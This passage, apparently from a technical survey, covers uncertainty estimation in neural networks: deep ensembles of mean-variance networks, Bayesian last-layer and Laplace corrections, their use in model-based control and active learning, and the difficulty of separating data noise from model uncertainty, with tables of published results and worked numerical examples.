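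They compared the ensemble with a single mean-variance network and with five networks trained on squared error, using the spread of the five networks' predictions as the entire predicted variance. The table shows the average loss on held-out data.

| Dataset | Five squared-error networks | One mean-variance network | Five mean-variance networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 17.28 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
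| Concrete | 16.07 | 3.22 | 3.06 |
| Energy | 9.54 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Kin8nm | 2.12 | −1.11 | −1.20 |
| Naval | −5.68 | −5.65 | −5.63 |
| Power | 35.78 | 2.82 | 2.79 |
| Protein | 40.98 | 2.87 | 2.83 |

Disagreement between networks is a poor substitute for a predicted variance because it leaves out the noise. On a dataset of song release years, intervals based on disagreement alone were meant to contain 80% of the targets but contained only 20%. The naval data are an exception, with errors close to zero. So most of the improvement comes from the variance head, and averaging five networks lowers the loss by a further 0.03 to 0.23 on the other six datasets.

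On the energy data, averaging five mean-variance networks reduced the RMSE of the predicted mean only from 2.11 to 2.09, while five squared-error networks reached 1.61. About 40% of the mean-variance ensemble's mean squared error was therefore misfit that averaging did not remove. The five networks probably all stalled in the way described earlier, and an error shared by every network does not show up as disagreement between them.

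The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (July 2026) calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, ahead of approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. It adds that their advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated. Their main drawback is that an ensemble of five networks needs five times the training and storage of a single network.

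### How Bayesian an ensemble is

Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, show that deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented as non-Bayesian, are also a crude approximation to Bayesian inference. A network trained with a weight penalty is at a peak of the posterior, so an ensemble replaces the posterior with a spike at each peak it has found. This covers several peaks but ignores their width.

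The correction gives each spike a width, which adds a term to the model variance on top of the disagreement between the networks. It treats only the last-layer weights of the mean as uncertain, so the width can be computed from a formula without retraining the networks. The correction barely changes the total variance where noise dominates. It matters when the aim is to estimate the underlying curve, because uncertainty about the curve comes only from the model variance.

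He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, reach a similar conclusion for extremely wide networks trained on squared error. An ensemble of such networks does not sample from any posterior, because the networks initially vary too little. Adding a fixed random function to each network before training corrects this, and they prove that the resulting predictions are more cautious.

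### Model uncertainty from a single network

Moberg, Svensson and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Linear Regression on Deep Representations*, get a model term from one mean-variance network. They keep its last hidden layer as fixed features z and replace the final weights of the mean with a Bayesian linear regression, in which the predicted variances act as known noise levels. The weights then have the covariance matrix

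V = (I/g + sum of z zᵀ/v over the training examples)⁻¹,

where g is the variance that the prior gives each weight. The total variance at a new input is v + zᵀVz. The second term is large where the features point in a direction that few training examples share.

Any fault in the variance head carries over to this method. If every predicted variance is nine times too small and the prior is weak, V is also about nine times too small, so the model term and the noise term are both too small. In the tests of Moberg and colleagues, the method roughly matched a deep ensemble. Its loss was 1.32 on the energy data and 0.95 on the yacht data, against 1.38 and 1.18 for the deep ensemble. An ensemble of five networks using this method was best or tied for best on nine of ten datasets.

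The Laplace approximation extends the idea to all the weights. It treats the posterior as a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with a covariance matrix S equal to the inverse of the curvature of the penalised loss. Where the loss is flat, the data hardly constrain the weights and the covariance is large. Immer and colleagues adapted the method to mean-variance networks, using natural parameters because they keep the approximate curvature positive. The total variance is

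J S Jᵀ + v,

where J lists how fast the predicted mean changes with each weight.

The same approximation sets the automatic layer-wise penalties mentioned earlier. Immer and colleagues choose them to maximise an estimate of the probability of the training data, averaged over all weights that the prior allows. Apart from a constant, its logarithm is

log-likelihood + log of the prior density at the trained weights + ½ ln det S.

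Each direction in which the data tightly constrain the weights lowers this score, and lowers it more when the penalty is weak. Weakening the penalty therefore raises the score only if the fit improves enough to outweigh this reduction, so the program can choose the penalties without held-out data. For larger networks the matrix is too big to store, so Immer and colleagues approximate it layer by layer.

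The next table shows how much the model term added to the log-likelihood on held-out data, where higher is better. All the networks have automatic penalties.

| Dataset | Ordinary loss, v alone | Ordinary loss, with model term | Natural parameters, v alone | Natural parameters, with model term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | −6.03 | −2.47 | −2.51 | −2.36 |
| Concrete | −3.62 | −2.88 | −2.99 | −2.93 |
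| Energy | −0.97 | −0.46 | −0.65 | −0.71 |
| Naval | −10.9 | 6.38 | 6.68 | 6.66 |
| Yacht | −1.27 | −0.05 | −0.60 | −0.51 |

The gains are largest for networks whose predicted variances were far too small on some held-out examples. A single factor fitted on held-out data might have partly corrected this, but Immer and colleagues did not make that comparison. The gains are small with natural parameters, and there are none on the energy and naval data. The model term added only 0.01 or 0.02 on the rotated images.

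The approximation covers only one peak of the posterior, which Immer and colleagues list as a limitation. Their formula also accounts for uncertainty in the predicted mean but not in the predicted variance, even though the variance function is usually harder to learn.

### Planning with a learned model

A robot controller can learn a model of how actions change the robot's state, then plan by simulating possible futures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* uses five mean-variance networks as the model, each trained on a resampled dataset. The planner simulates 20 copies of the robot for each candidate sequence of actions, sampling each copy's next state from one network's Gaussian, and picks the sequence with the highest average reward.

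If each copy uses the same network at every step, the two kinds of uncertainty stay separate. The spread among copies that share a network reflects noise, and the spread between the average results of different networks reflects uncertainty about the model.

The planner often has to evaluate states that the robot has never visited. In those states the predicted variance sometimes collapsed to zero or grew towards infinity, which disrupted planning. The researchers therefore added the limits on the log-variance described earlier, which they report helped significantly. The limits only rule out extreme values, so any warning that a state is unfamiliar has to come from the disagreement.

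The researchers compared four models on simulated control tasks. Ensembles of mean-variance networks did best on every task except the simplest, balancing a pole on a cart. Single mean-variance networks came next, then ensembles of networks that predict only a mean, and then a single network of that kind. On a simulated running robot, the full method needed 1/8 and 1/125 as much experience as two leading methods that learn without a model.

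Moberg and colleagues repeated two of these tasks. On the pole task, a single mean-variance network did poorly, so including the model's own uncertainty mattered. On a robot-arm reaching task, a single network did as well as an ensemble. Better uncertainty estimates therefore improve control only on some tasks.

### Choosing which data to label

In active learning, a program chooses which examples to measure next, and it should look for high disagreement instead of high predicted variance. *CAAL* applies this to properties of atmospheric particles that are expensive to measure or simulate. It scores each candidate by

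disagreement × (1 − predicted noise),

after rescaling both quantities to run from 0 to 1 across the candidates. The second factor steers the choice away from examples whose labels would be mostly noise.

The main test used 1,000 simulated scenarios of 25 hourly samples each. An ensemble started with 100 labelled scenarios and received 30 more in each of 20 rounds. The table gives the best R² that each selection rule reached, where R² is the share of the targets' variance that the predictions explain.

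| Selection rule | Best R² |
|---|---|
| CAAL score | 0.762 |
| Largest disagreement | 0.737 |
| Random | 0.731 |
| Largest total variance | 0.725 |
| Largest predicted noise | 0.704 |
| No selection, all training data | 0.697 |
| Smallest predicted noise | 0.618 |

With the CAAL score, the ensemble matched the accuracy of training on all the data with 54.4% of the labels. Random selection matched it with 67.8% and also beat it. A random subset shouldn't do better than the full dataset, so probably either the full-data result was weak or taking each rule's best result inflated every rule's score. It is fairer to compare CAAL's 0.762 with random selection's 0.731. On measurements of soot particles from the Beijing region, the figures were 0.734 and 0.723.

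The advantage also depended on the training loss. The networks in the table learned the mean from squared error, and only a tenth of the variance loss reached the shared trunk. With the ordinary Gaussian loss, the CAAL score and random selection both reached 0.730. With beta-NLL at β = 0.5, the CAAL score did worse than random selection, at 0.714 against 0.728. The CAAL score relies on separating noise from model uncertainty, so a poor separation limits how well it can work.

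### Misfit that counts as noise

The formula adds its two terms correctly, but that doesn't guarantee that the first measures noise and the second measures model uncertainty. Nix and Weigend already described their predicted variance as noise plus misfit, and in their laser experiment it was mostly misfit.

In the earlier example, the networks predicted means of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Suppose the true mean is 1.5 and the true noise variance is 0.04. With many training examples at this input, each network's variance head learns the average squared residual around that network's mean. These averages are 0.53, 0.29 and 0.13.

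| Quantity | True value | Ensemble's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Data noise | 0.04 | 0.317 |
| Squared error of the average mean | 0.25 | 0.027 |
| Total | 0.29 | 0.343 |

The total variance is nearly right, but its split between noise and model uncertainty is badly wrong. An active-learning program using this split would treat the input as noisy but well understood and collect its data elsewhere. The total is slightly too high because it counts disagreement between the networks twice. Each head's variance already includes its own network's distance from the true mean, and the formula then adds the spread of the means.

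The heads have no residuals to learn from at an input far from the training data. If they still predict a variance of 0.04, the total variance is 0.067, while the true squared error averages 0.29. Neither term then includes the shared error.

In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue that this problem affects the widely used methods in general. Bias, the error that remains after averaging over repeated training, raises the estimate of data noise and lowers the estimate of model uncertainty. They add that each method captures only some sources of variation. For example, a deep ensemble varies the starting weights but not the training data, so it does not measure how much the predicted mean would change with a different training sample.

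The usual definitions hide how hard it is to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction, describes disagreement between models as epistemic uncertainty "by definition". On that definition, five networks that give the same wrong answer have no model uncertainty. Kendall and Gal found another sign that the two kinds overlap. Whichever kind they modelled alone, it ranked the pixels in almost the same order, and they suggest that each partly makes up for the absence of the other.

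The two terms can also be on different scales. *CLEAR* (2025) points out that most methods add them with equal weight, although either may be far too small, and it introduces an adjustable weight between them. Suppose the true variance is 4 in two equally common regions. It is all noise in the first, where the ensemble predicts 1, and all model uncertainty in the second, where the ensemble predicts 7. A single correction factor fitted on held-out data would be 2.3, which gives variances of 2.3 and 16. The intervals would still be too narrow in the first region, and the intervals in the second, which were already too wide, would become wider.

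Some recent methods aim to separate the two kinds of uncertainty more cleanly. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) trains a variance network and a Bayesian network separately, with each complementing the other, and reports that this disentangles the two uncertainties. It also warns that the estimates contain errors and advises checking them on data from the intended application.

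Training on more data, as Kendall and Gal did, only partly checks whether the predicted variance is noise. Disagreement should shrink with more data and noise should not, but the misfit of a network that is too small would not shrink either, so it would still be mistaken for noise. Repeated measurements at the same input are a better test because their scatter around their own average does not depend on any model. If repeated trips on a route have a variance of 0.04 and the network predicts 0.32, the remaining 0.28 is misfit. When inputs never repeat exactly, an analyst can compare close neighbours instead, but this overstates the noise where the mean changes quickly, as with the pseudo-labels described earlier.
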